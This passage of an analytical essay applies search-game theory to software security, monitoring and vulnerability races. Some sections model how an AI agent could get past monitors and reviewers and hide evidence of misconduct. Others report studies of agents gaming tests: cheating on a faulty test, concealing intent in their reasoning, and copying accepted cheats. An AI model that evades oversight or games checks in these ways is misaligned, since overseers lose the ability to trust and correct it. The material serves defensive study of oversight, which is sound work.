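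For example, let the copy be on the drive with probability 0.6 and in the archive with probability 0.4. A look takes one hour on the drive and three in the archive, and finds the copy half the time on the drive and nine times in ten in the archive. The index is 0.6 × 0.5/1 = 0.30 for the drive and 0.4 × 0.9/3 = 0.12 for the archive. Each failed look multiplies the index of that place by its overlook probability, so successive looks have these indices:

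| Look | Drive | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.300 | 0.120 |
| 2nd | 0.150 | 0.012 |
| 3rd | 0.075 | 0.001 |
| 4th | 0.038 | – |
| 5th | 0.019 | – |
| 6th | 0.009 | – |

The team should search the drive twice, then the archive, then the drive three more times before returning to the archive. It doesn't need to recalculate the probabilities after each failure, because that would multiply both indices by the same number.

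If an opponent chooses the hiding place and looks are equally reliable everywhere, the opponent's best strategy is still to use each place with probability proportional to its search cost. For *n* equal boxes, if a look in the right box succeeds with probability *d*, the average number of looks under best play rises to *n*/*d* − (*n* − 1)/2. With 100 folders, a careful agent that never misses the item when it opens the right folder needs 50.5 openings on average, and a careless agent that misses it half the time needs 150.5. The careless agent would have to open folders about three times as fast to find the item in the same average time.

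### When the hider expects the index rule

Real searches are usually more reliable in some places than in others. *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook, 2022) covers this case for any number of boxes. The index rule is still the best response if the searcher knows the hider's probabilities. But a searcher who follows it with the wrong probabilities is predictable, and the hider can exploit that.

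They proved that a hider playing well uses every box at least some of the time. If the hider never used one box, the searcher would never look there, and it would become the perfect hiding place. A searcher facing *n* boxes need only choose at random among at most *n* sequences that follow the index rule and differ only in which box comes first when several have the same index. With the right probabilities, the average search time is the same wherever the object is.

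If the hider uses each box with probability proportional to *t*/*d*, all the indices are equal at the start, but they don't stay equal. In one of Lidbetter's examples, there are two boxes, and a look in either takes one unit of time. A look in the box that holds the object finds it with probability 1/2 if that is the first box and 15/16 if it is the second. Under the *t*/*d* rule, the hider uses the first box 65% of the time, and the search takes 2.46 looks on average. The best probability for the hider is 79%, which raises the average to 2.49. A failed look in the second box almost rules it out, which is a reason for the hider to use that box less.

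This improvement of about 1% is typical. Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, developed a method that calculates both sides' best strategies to any desired precision. They applied it to thousands of random games with two to eight boxes, where each look took one to five units of time and had a 10% to 90% chance of success. In 95% of these games, the simple rule came within 1.78% of the best possible average. A company can rarely estimate its chance of overlooking a flaw to that accuracy, so it has little to gain from the exact solution.

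### A hider who moves

A hider who can move may return to a place the searcher has left. In Isaacs's game of the princess and the monster in a dark room, the monster catches the princess when she comes within a small distance *r*. If she stays still in a room of area *A*, the monster can cover the room by sweeping a strip 2*r* wide along a route about *A*/(2*r*) long. If it chooses at random which end of the route to start from, it finds her halfway along on average, which takes a time of *A*/(4*r*) at a speed of one, as Gal (2013) explains in *Search Games*.

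Gal solved the game with a moving princess in the late 1970s. She should repeatedly go to a random point and wait there for a while. If she moves too often, she is more likely to run into the monster, and if she waits too long, a systematic search will find her. The monster should divide the room into narrow rectangles and repeatedly pick one at random to search, regardless of earlier choices.

The result is close to Koopman's random search, because the monster learns little from earlier sweeps about where the princess is now. The search takes about *A*/(2*r*) on average, twice as long as when the princess stays still. In a room of 1,000 square metres, a monster who moves at one metre a second and can detect her from half a metre away needs about 500 seconds on average if she stays still and 1,000 if she moves.

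The solution depends on the shape of the space. In a narrow corridor, the monster could start at a random end and walk to the other, but a more complicated strategy reduces the average capture time by about 8.6%. According to *The "Princess and Monster" game on an interval*, nobody had studied this case because the simple strategy seemed obviously best.

Norris solved the box game for a hider who can move after every failed look. The value of the game is the sum of *t*/*d* over all the boxes. In the example with the drive and the archive, an agent that could keep moving its copy would raise the average search time from 3.25 hours to four. With *n* equal boxes and looks that never miss, the average rises from (*n* + 1)/2 looks to *n*, which is nearly double when *n* is large.

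### Relocating a secret

A defender can also be the hider. Suppose a company keeps a password in one of 1,000 places, and a criminal's AI agent checks ten places an hour. If the password stays where it is, the agent needs about 50 hours on average and is certain to find it within 100. If the company moves the password to a random place before every check, the agent learns nothing from earlier failures. Each check has a one in 1,000 chance of success, so the average rises to 100 hours.

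| Hours of searching | Chance of finding a fixed password | Chance if it moves before every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 39% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% |
| 200 | 100% | 86% |

Relocation means the agent is no longer guaranteed to find the password, but it makes almost no difference in the first ten hours. No other way of moving the password can more than double the average search time in this model, because an agent that picks a place at random each time has a one in 1,000 chance on every check, even if the company watches each one and moves the password in response. An agent that checks twice as fast therefore cancels the whole benefit.

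The company can get most of this benefit without moving the password so often. If it moves the password every *m* checks, finding it takes an average of 1,000 − (*m* − 1)/2 checks. Moving it every 100 checks, or once every ten hours, makes the average search last 95 hours.

Relocation can also backfire if the choice of place is predictable. Suppose an administrator picks one of 20 favourite places half the time and one of the other 980 the rest of the time. An agent that knows this habit finds a fixed password in about 26 hours on average by trying the favourites first. If the administrator instead chooses a new place in the same way before every check, each favourite has a 2.5% chance of holding the password at every check, so an agent that checks only favourites finds it in four hours on average.

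The same limit applies to a common defence in operating systems, which loads parts of a program at random positions in memory to hide them from attackers. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, found that choosing new positions more often adds at most one bit of security, which doubles the average search time. Their attack had to search about 65,000 positions and took 216 seconds on average, so constant rearrangement could have extended it to about seven minutes at most. With 1,024 times as many positions, it would have taken about 61 hours. A defender facing faster searchers gains far more from adding hiding places than from moving a secret among the existing ones.

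### When the attacker needs several steps

Rearrangement can help a defender much more if an attacker needs several pieces of information that are all valid at the same time. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight model an attacker who has to discover a secret key one part at a time. In their example, the key has four parts with 256 possible values each, and the attacker can tell when a guess at one part is right. If the key never changes, the attacker needs 514 guesses on average.

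If the system changes the key every 25 guesses, the attacker has to find all four parts within 25 guesses or start again. The chance of succeeding is the number of ways to choose four guesses out of 25, divided by 256⁴, or about one in 340,000. The average number of guesses needed rises to about 8.5 million.

This protection depends heavily on the attacker's speed. An attacker who is ten times faster makes 250 guesses before the key changes and has a one in 27 chance of succeeding before each change. The average falls to about 6,700 guesses, and each guess takes a tenth as long, so the attacker succeeds more than 12,000 times sooner. When the attacker rarely finishes before a change, the chance of completing four steps in time grows roughly with the fourth power of speed. A defender who set the interval between changes with human attackers in mind could lose nearly all the protection against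 AI agents.

Changing the key more often restores the protection but slows programs. Evans and colleagues report an average slowdown of 14% when one type of key was changed every 100 milliseconds. Some attacks leave even less time, because an attacker can exploit an accidentally revealed memory address within about two round trips over the network. *Adelie* (2022) describes a system that keeps moving the code of Linux drivers, which control devices, so that a revealed address is useful for less time. The system avoids copying the code on each move, so frequent moves take less work.

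None of this helps if the flaw doesn't depend on what the defender rearranges. A refund form that accepts negative amounts will accept them wherever its code is in memory.

### Accidental flaws and deliberate hiding

Most software flaws are accidental, so for them the value of the game is a worst case. In the two-box example, the best mixed strategy takes at most 3.25 hours on average, whether or not an opponent placed the flaw. But if an accidental flaw is equally likely to be in either place, searching the drive first takes only 2.5 hours on average. The same order takes four hours if an informed opponent put the flaw in the archive. The team should therefore start with the drive unless it thinks it is more likely than not to be facing such an opponent.

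This worst case is the longest average search that even a clever hider could force on a skilled attacker. An attacker who knows where programmers often make mistakes will usually need less time, so a company should not use the worst case to estimate how long a flaw will stay hidden from criminals.

The guarantee also requires the searcher to know every possible hiding place and to recognise the flaw on sight. Reviewers who cannot recognise a planted back door will not find it, whatever order they search in.

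The game fits passwords and keys better, because their owners can choose them at random. It also suits decoys, since a defender decides where to put them. *Problems of search and pursuit of unmanned aerial vehicles* (2023) describes John Danskin's study of a related game, in which the searcher divides effort among areas that contain false targets as well as the real one.

Search games also describe concealed misconduct, as long as the agent has already misbehaved and only has to hide the evidence from an auditor. The agent may hide it less randomly than the theory recommends. A company that runs the same model could ask it many times where it would hide such evidence, and use the answers as starting probabilities for the index rule. But the model may answer differently if it recognises the test, so the company should also search places the model never mentions.

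## When attempts to find a flaw can be noticed

A criminal who has a copy of a program can test it for months without anyone noticing. But on a company's live payment service, every odd input leaves a record. The company's own AI agents also leave records if it monitors what they do. When attempts leave records, the searcher has to find a flaw before the defender notices an attempt and stops the search.

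### Success before detection

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *r* and triggers detection with probability *u*, and no attempt does both. The first detection ends the search at once. Let *P* be the chance that the searcher succeeds before then. The next attempt succeeds with probability *r*. With probability 1 − *r* − *u*, nothing happens and the searcher is back where it started, with the same chance *P*. Therefore

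*P* = *r* + (1 − *r* − *u*)*P*, which gives *P* = *r*/(*r* + *u*).

If *r* = 0.001 and *u* = 0.01, *P* is 0.001/0.011, or about 9%. Detection is ten times as likely as success on each attempt, so it comes first ten times out of eleven.

Speed does not appear in the formula. On average, the searcher succeeds or triggers detection after 91 attempts, which take four and a half hours at 20 attempts an hour and less than three minutes at 2,000. The chance of success is 9% at both speeds. Skill still helps the searcher, since either doubling *r* or halving *u* raises the chance to 17%.

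A company can rarely be sure of *u*. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

### Response delay

Few defenders can stop a search the moment they detect it. If the searcher makes *m* more attempts during the response delay, it fails only if it had no success before the detection and has none in those *m* attempts. The chance of success is therefore

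*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*m* × *u*/(*r* + *u*).

With 1,000 more attempts, (1 − *r*)^*m* is about 0.37. The chance of failure is 0.37 × 10/11, or 33%, so the chance of success rises from 9% to 67%.

Speed matters because *m* is the number of attempts an hour multiplied by the response delay. With a delay of 30 minutes, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts an hour | Attempts during the delay | Chance of success, immediate stop | Chance of success, 30-minute delay |
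|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 9% | 10% |
| 200 | 100 | 9% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 67% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 9% | almost 100% |

To keep the chance of success at 10%, the company has to respond within about ten attempts. That gives it half an hour against the slowest searcher in the table, but only 18 seconds against one that makes 2,000 attempts an hour. A faster response helps more than better detection. At 2,000 attempts an hour, a monitor that is ten times as likely to detect each attempt lowers the chance of success only from 67% to 64%. Cutting the delay to three minutes instead lowers it to 18%.

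Half an hour is a realistic figure. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system for monitoring its own coding agents. IT Brief reports that the system reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends and alerts teams to investigate. The full response delay also includes the rest of the interaction and the investigation. Faster reviews could eventually allow OpenAI to check actions before its agents take them.

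Stopping every agent at the first alarm is disruptive if the monitor also reacts to honest work. If a company's agents take 2,000 honest actions an hour and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will halt all the agents about twice an hour. The company could investigate first, but that would lengthen the delay. It could also stop only the agent that triggered the alarm, but the others could then continue, and the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − (10/11)^10, or 61%.

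### Defenders who inspect at random times

The 9% is independent of speed only if the monitor examines every attempt. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, consider a defender who inspects a network at random times while an intruder moves through it step by step. Suppose the intruder takes *a* steps an hour on average and the defender makes *b* inspections. The next event is then a step with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), which has the same form as *r*/(*r* + *u*). An intruder who needs *n* steps must get all of them in before the next inspection, and the chance of this is

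(*a*/(*a* + *b*))^*n*.

In their examples, the intruder averages two steps per inspection and has a 44% chance of finishing a two-step route in time, or 13% for a five-step route. For an intruder ten times as fast, the chances rise to 91% and 78%. The defender would have to inspect ten times as often to bring the chances back down to 44% and 13%.

Human review has the same weakness when reviewers read a fixed number of actions an hour. If an agent makes 2,000 attempts an hour and a reviewer reads 20 of them, recognising every bad one, *u* is 0.01. If the agent becomes ten times faster and the reviewer still reads 20 an hour, *u* falls to 0.001. The agent's chance of succeeding before it is detected then rises from 9% to 50%, even if the company responds immediately.

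Kouam and Rass assume their detectors never miss an intruder who reaches a protected point. If half of all inspections missed the intruder, the chances of going undetected in their original example would rise to 64% for two steps and 33% for five.

Secrecy can also help the defender. In another of their examples, the intruder can take either of two short routes, each with an 80% chance of success, or a longer one with a 35% chance, and the defender can protect one point. An intruder who knows which short route the defender has protected takes the other and still has an 80% chance. If the defender secretly chose between the two short routes at random, the intruder's best chance would fall to 40%. Kouam and Rass leave out such mixed strategies because they think companies often find them hard to apply.

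### From software to oversight and containment

These calculations assume that a searcher can repeat its trials under the same conditions. This is true of software, because anyone can restart a program and give it the same input, and of containment, because engineers can reset a test machine. But nobody can reset a human reviewer, so *u* may rise after one suspicious code change and fall when the reviewer is tired.

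The searcher also needs a visible sign of success, such as a program crashing or a blocked connection opening. An agent that gets a bad change past a reviewer may not know whether the reviewer missed it or has not reported it yet. If the agent cannot tell and keeps trying, its chance of succeeding before the first detection is still 9%, but the company will almost certainly learn of the search. With *u* = 0.01, the chance of making 1,000 attempts without being detected is about one in 23,000.

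Defenders have the same difficulty when they test their oversight, because nothing crashes when a reviewer approves a bad change. A company therefore has to measure its reviewers with planted bad changes, much as it can measure its agents with planted flaws.

A software flaw normally remains until someone repairs it, so the repair delay limits how long an attacker can use it. A flaw in oversight may last only from Friday afternoon to Monday, and it can also appear because the agents have changed while the monitor has not. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that AISI's tests of leading models indicate a weakening in many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems.

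Finally, the formula treats detections as independent, but a monitor can have blind spots just as a searcher can. Suppose that for half of all kinds of attempt, the monitor detects 2% of attempts, and that it never detects the other kinds. The average *u* is still 0.01. But an agent that happens to stick to one kind has a 5% chance of success if the monitor can detect that kind, and will eventually succeed if it can't. Its overall chance is 52%, rather than the 9% that the average gives. Any such variation in *u* raises the searcher's chance, so a company should measure detection separately for each kind of attempt.

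### Searches that nobody intends

An agent can find a flaw without looking for one. AISI says monitoring should detect mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. In large-scale use, a model receives so many different requests that even very rare behaviour eventually occurs. If a behaviour has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring per request, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of revealing it, but it is almost certain to occur over a million requests.

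*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict such behaviour from small tests. The researchers estimate the probability *p* of the behaviour for each test request and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). The highest scores rise by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in the number of requests, so the researchers fit a straight line through the ten highest and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

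For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests produces the behaviour once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst of 100,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries.

Some of the tests involved no attacker. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 descriptions of its job, such as sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would avoid a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. A model may act differently in a real task than its answers suggest, and Jones and colleagues assume that later requests resemble the test requests.

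Training is also a search. A model tries many ways of doing a task, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, a single accidental success can make the model more likely to exploit it again, so *r* grows during the search. A monitor can make this worse if its verdicts affect the score. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites earlier work in which developers trained agents this way. Under strong training pressure, the agents continued to cheat, but their written reasoning no longer revealed the intention. In the formula, training lowered *u* without lowering *r*.

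### What safety tests leave out

Developers often test an agent's safety with a benchmark, a fixed set of situations in which it might do harm. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much three such benchmarks miss. Their study covered 12 simulated settings, including email, travel and online shopping, in which agents act through software tools.

For each setting, a language model first turned the benchmark's unsafe cases into short rules that would have prevented them. A second step generated 500 new situations. The researchers then added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and removed each situation once the agent handled it safely. Any situation still unsafe after the last rule counted as a gap in the benchmark.

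Most of the situations involve ordinary or ambiguous requests and no malicious user. In one, a user asks the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different one, which may be fraudulent.

On average across the 12 settings, 45% of the new situations were gaps for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger models had fewer gaps. In five settings where GPT-4o-mini averaged 56%, GPT-5 averaged 9%. So Chen and colleagues' main conclusion, that benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe patterns, depends on the model. The program that judged safety is also wrong about 8.5% of the time, which makes the GPT-5 figure especially uncertain.

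The researchers generated situations that were likely to go wrong, so these percentages don't measure the chance of harm in normal use. They do show that passing a benchmark doesn't rule out flaws, just as searching only some of the places doesn't rule out a hidden object. In two settings, the researchers varied the number of new situations from ten to 100, and the share of gaps rose at first and then levelled off. The level depended on the setting, so a company can't assume that a test large enough for one tool is large enough for another.

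### Agents that copy one another

When agents can see each other's work, one agent's success may make the next agent's more likely. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

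Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 that shared a record of earlier submissions. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If 16 agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, about one of them would cheat on average. But if the other 15 see that one agent's cheat was accepted, and respond as agents did in Vaid's teams, about 14 of them will cheat too. A risk estimate based on agents working alone would leave out this effect.

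In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone who saw this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see it.

An accepted cheat gives agents both a method that works and a sign that cheating is allowed. To separate the two effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, and 68% copied it when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. The apparent permission therefore increased copying, but many agents used the method without it.

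This challenges the assumption that detection stops the search. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so *u* was above 99%. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there then cheated too. If the reviewer missed their cheats at the same rate, it would probably catch all or nearly all of them. With a less reliable reviewer, each detected cheat could lead to several more attempts, some of which would get through. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record prevents this.

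The cheating partly carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, even though its record was empty. Agents whose first record had also been empty cheated 32% of the time. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

Some models copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company should test the exact model and setting it plans to use.

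### Spread and warnings

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

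Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Copying may not explain the whole difference, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, with no cheat to copy. All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

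Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among a group of agents through a message board. It is unclear how much the board contributed, because agents probably found it only if they were already exploring how to cheat.

Warnings helped most when they came early. In Vaid's teams, an honest teammate warned agents about the faulty test and the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record already showed it as accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

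Agents that warn about an exploit may be unable to stop it. tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment from September 2026 in which one agent found a way to get fake proofs past an automatic grader, and the method spread through a shared library. About 24% of the agents objected, and some checked the fakes or filed complaints, but they could not stop the others. The group had solved 37 problems honestly before the exploit, which then helped it get through the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. A monitor that took half an hour to respond would have been too late.

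## The race between attack and repair

When a criminal searches a private copy of the payment software, the company can't detect the attempts. So it has to find the same flaw and repair it before the criminal can use it.

### Who finds the flaw first

Suppose the criminal finds a given flaw at a search rate of *a* a year and the company finds it at a rate of *m*. The reasoning is the same as for success before detection, with the company's discovery taking the place of detection. The criminal is therefore first with probability

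*a*/(*a* + *m*).

If both sides work at equal rates, the criminal has a 50% chance of winning the race. If both become ten times faster, the chance is still 50%, because the ratio of their rates stays the same. If only the criminal becomes ten times faster, it rises to 91%.

The formula has no deadline, so it assumes both sides search until one finds the flaw. It also takes both rates as given, although a real attacker can choose how hard to search.

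### Adding the repair delay

If the company finds the flaw first, the criminal can still find it during the repair delay, *d*. The criminal fails only if the company is first, which has probability *m*/(*a* + *m*), and the criminal then finds nothing for a time *d*, which has probability e^(−*ad*). The criminal's chance of finding the flaw before the repair is therefore

*P* = 1 − e^(−*ad*) × *m*/(*a* + *m*).

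Let both rates be 1 a year and the repair delay 0.1 year, or about 37 days. Then *P* is 1 − 0.905 × 0.5, or 55%. Faster search changes it as follows:

| Speed of both searches | Chance if repair takes 37 days | Chance if repair speeds up equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 55% | 55% |
| 10× | 82% | 55% |
| 100× | almost 100% | 55% |

At ten times the speed, the criminal can do in 37 days the searching that used to take a year. The company still finds the flaw first in half of cases, but doing so helps it much less than before.

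Searching faster than the criminal helps the company only up to a point. If the criminal's rate stays at 1 and the company's rises to 10, *P* falls from 55% to 18%. Even if the company found the flaw instantly, *P* would still be 9.5%, because the repair would take 37 days. If the criminal were ten times faster, *P* would be 63% even with instant discovery.

Faster search on both sides makes the criminal more likely to get the flaw, but it shortens the time the criminal can use it. A criminal who finds the flaw first can use it until the company also finds it, which takes another 1/*m* years on average, and repairs it. The average time of use, counting cases where the criminal never gets the flaw as zero, falls from 202 days at base speed to 43 days at ten times that speed and 37 days at a hundred times. This helps a lot against a spy who wants to read messages for a year, but not against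 a thief who can copy the customer database in an hour.

### Paddy and Brian

An attacker who usually finds flaws after the defender does can still win, because one flaw may be enough. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson gives the example of Paddy, a lone attacker working for the Irish Republican Army who wants the British Army's list of informers, and Brian, who has to stop him. The army uses a system like Windows 2000, which Anderson supposes has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear.

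Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the benefit of ten million hours of testing a year. With a million bugs, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours on average. Paddy therefore finds one bug in a year and Brian finds about 10,000, which is only 1% of the total. There is a 99% chance that Brian has missed Paddy's bug. (Anderson gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but that would take about 100 million hours. The correction makes the argument stronger.)

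Brian is 10,000 times as likely as Paddy to be the first to find any particular bug. But if there are a million bugs and both keep searching long enough, Paddy will be first to about 100. If both become a thousand times faster, Paddy is still first to about 100 bugs, but finds 63 of those in the first 37 days instead of the first hundred years. A repair delay of 37 days would then double the total to about 200, because Paddy could also use bugs that Brian had found but Microsoft had not yet repaired. At the original speed, the same delay would add only a tenth of a bug.

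Anderson considers three ways the attacker's advantage might shrink. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs about 100 volunteers, but their combined 100,000 hours are still only 1% of Brian's. Perhaps one change can remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler prevents a whole class of memory errors. Or the developers can make the security-critical part of the system small enough to find all its bugs. If that part had 100 equally hard-to-find bugs, Paddy would have only a 1% chance of ever finding any of them before Brian. Anderson thought software makers were unlikely to build such systems soon, because doing so would make applications harder to develop.

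The example treats all bugs as equally hard to find. If some are much easier, both men find those first, and Brian's work removes more of the bugs Paddy would have found. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that a bug and a working attack are different products, and that an attack may need several flaws in combination. In 2024, one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for an unknown way into an iPhone. If an attack needed three independent flaws, each with the 55% chance above, the attacker would find all three at most 16% of the time.

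### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Brian's repairs hinder Paddy only when they fix bugs that Paddy would also have found. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured how often flaws were rediscovered, using more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second party independently reported it before it became public. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for the browser Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for the phone system Android and 3.4% for the encryption library OpenSSL, where only two flaws were rediscovered. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

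The research organisation RAND reported much lower figures in the same year in *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), which covers flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker learns of them. Herr and colleagues cite its finding that other people publicly rediscovered 5.76% of such flaws within a year and fewer than 1% within 90 days. On average, 6.9 years passed between private discovery and public disclosure, according to RAND's press release, quoted by Flashpoint.

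Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap to differences in data and method. They used flaw records kept by the makers of popular programs, and many people search those programs with similar tools. They counted Google's automatic testing system as one of the parties finding flaws. RAND used a small private collection of flaws and could count only rediscoveries that became public. Its figures would therefore leave out any rediscovery by a second government that also kept the flaw secret. Herr and colleagues' records miss some rediscoveries too, because people have little reason to report a flaw that has already been disclosed.

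Even for a single program, the estimated rediscovery rate depends on the method. An earlier study put Chrome's rate at 4.6%, less than half their figure. They had also lowered their first estimate for Chrome, partly because some apparent rediscoveries were duplicates generated by Google's testing system.

A low rediscovery rate can have two causes with different implications. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017), Lillian Ablon of RAND notes that flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, so disclosing one protects users only modestly. Or flaws may be so hard to find that a rival is unlikely to find the same one. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla had already doubted the long-term benefit of finding and repairing flaws.

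At RAND's rate, rivals have a 0.6% chance of finding a flaw during a 37-day repair delay. A defender in 2017 could therefore reasonably think a few more weeks of secrecy carried little risk.

### Whether AI tools agree more often

The Linux kernel's developers now expect security bugs found by AI to "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day", according to *Security bugs* in the kernel's documentation. They treat every such bug as public, a rule that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, proposed in May 2026 in an exchange with the developer Willy Tarreau (Tarreau 2026, in *Documentation*).

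Suppose one other person finds a given kernel bug each day on average. Somebody else will almost certainly find it within seven days, which is now the usual limit on keeping a kernel bug private. Most of these people will be honest, but if one in 100 is a criminal, the chance that a criminal finds the bug is about 7% in seven days and 31% in 37 days.

The rule comes from the security team's experience, and the team has not published a measured rate. Outsiders discussed a third of the flaws from OpenAI's Linux search, which is consistent with the rule. Controlled tests suggest that whether models find the same flaws depends strongly on the type of flaw. In Simecek and colleagues' test of 95 flaws, all ten models found the same 21, and 18 of those were in code written in JavaScript or PHP, two languages common on websites. Nine of the 11 flaws that no model found were in C, the language of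 most operating systems. A typical model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws in four runs but 31% of the C flaws. Models may agree less in ordinary searches, because the models in this test were told which files to read.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, found much less agreement. They gave three models the files containing six flaws that public records link to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and had each model make three attempts at each flaw. Only six of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw. The models often settled early on another plausible suspect in the same file and missed the intended one.

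This result is probably too low for today's agents. David and Gervais ran the test in May 2026 and gave each attempt a small budget, with a limit of 15 minutes per stage. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accounted for five of the six successes. The model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 has an identifier from May 2025, so they may have tested an older model.

The models' success rate, which averaged 11%, also varied widely between flaws. They found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD in four of nine attempts, but never found four of the others. If each attempt has a four in nine chance, ten independent attempts would find the FreeBSD flaw 99.7% of the time. Many searchers with AI tools can therefore find the same easy flaw within a day, even though they rarely find the same hard ones. These tests don't give a rate comparable with the 2017 figures.

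### When a rumour is enough

Rivals can narrow their search once they know roughly what a defender has found. Madhavapeddy (2026) describes repairing a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers, in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*. The flaw let people request files outside the folder a server should share. Madhavapeddy had received a private report the week before from someone who had found the flaw with an Anthropic model.

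Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to look for problems of this general kind in the affected code. One model refused for safety reasons, but another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found several related flaws. The agent also built a working attack on a local test server in less than a minute. Madhavapeddy then posted a proposed fix publicly for others to check, and within about ten minutes his website received requests that matched the flaw. A release would normally have followed a week or two later.

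The ten minutes are weaker evidence than the agent's success, because automatic scanners send such requests to many websites and the timing does not prove that anyone had read the fix. But Madhavapeddy lists other fast cases. The first attempt to exploit a flaw in the programming tool marimo came within nine hours of the flaw's publication, although nobody had published a working example of an attack. For a flaw in the AI tool Langflow, the first attempt came after 20 hours.

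He also cites an experiment in which an agent using the older model GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their descriptions and 7% when it did not. In the race formula, a hint raises *a* during the repair delay. If the hint makes the criminal ten times faster only during that delay, the 55% chance rises to 82%, the same as if both sides had been ten times faster throughout.

Security teams have traditionally avoided giving attackers hints by embargoing a flaw, or keeping it secret until a fix is ready. This makes sense only if secrecy slows attackers more than it slows the repair. Suppose a private repair takes 30 days, followed by seven days in which users install the fix and criminals can study it, while a public repair takes ten days in all. A criminal finds the flaw at an average rate of once a year without a hint and 20 times a year with one. The chance that the criminal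 finds it after the company does but before users have installed the fix is 37% with the embargo and 42% without it.

Now suppose that better agents can find the flaw at a rate of 20 a year even without a hint. The chance with the embargo rises to 87%, while the chance without it stays at 42%. The embargo is now a mistake, because it keeps the flaw open for an extra 27 days without slowing the criminal.

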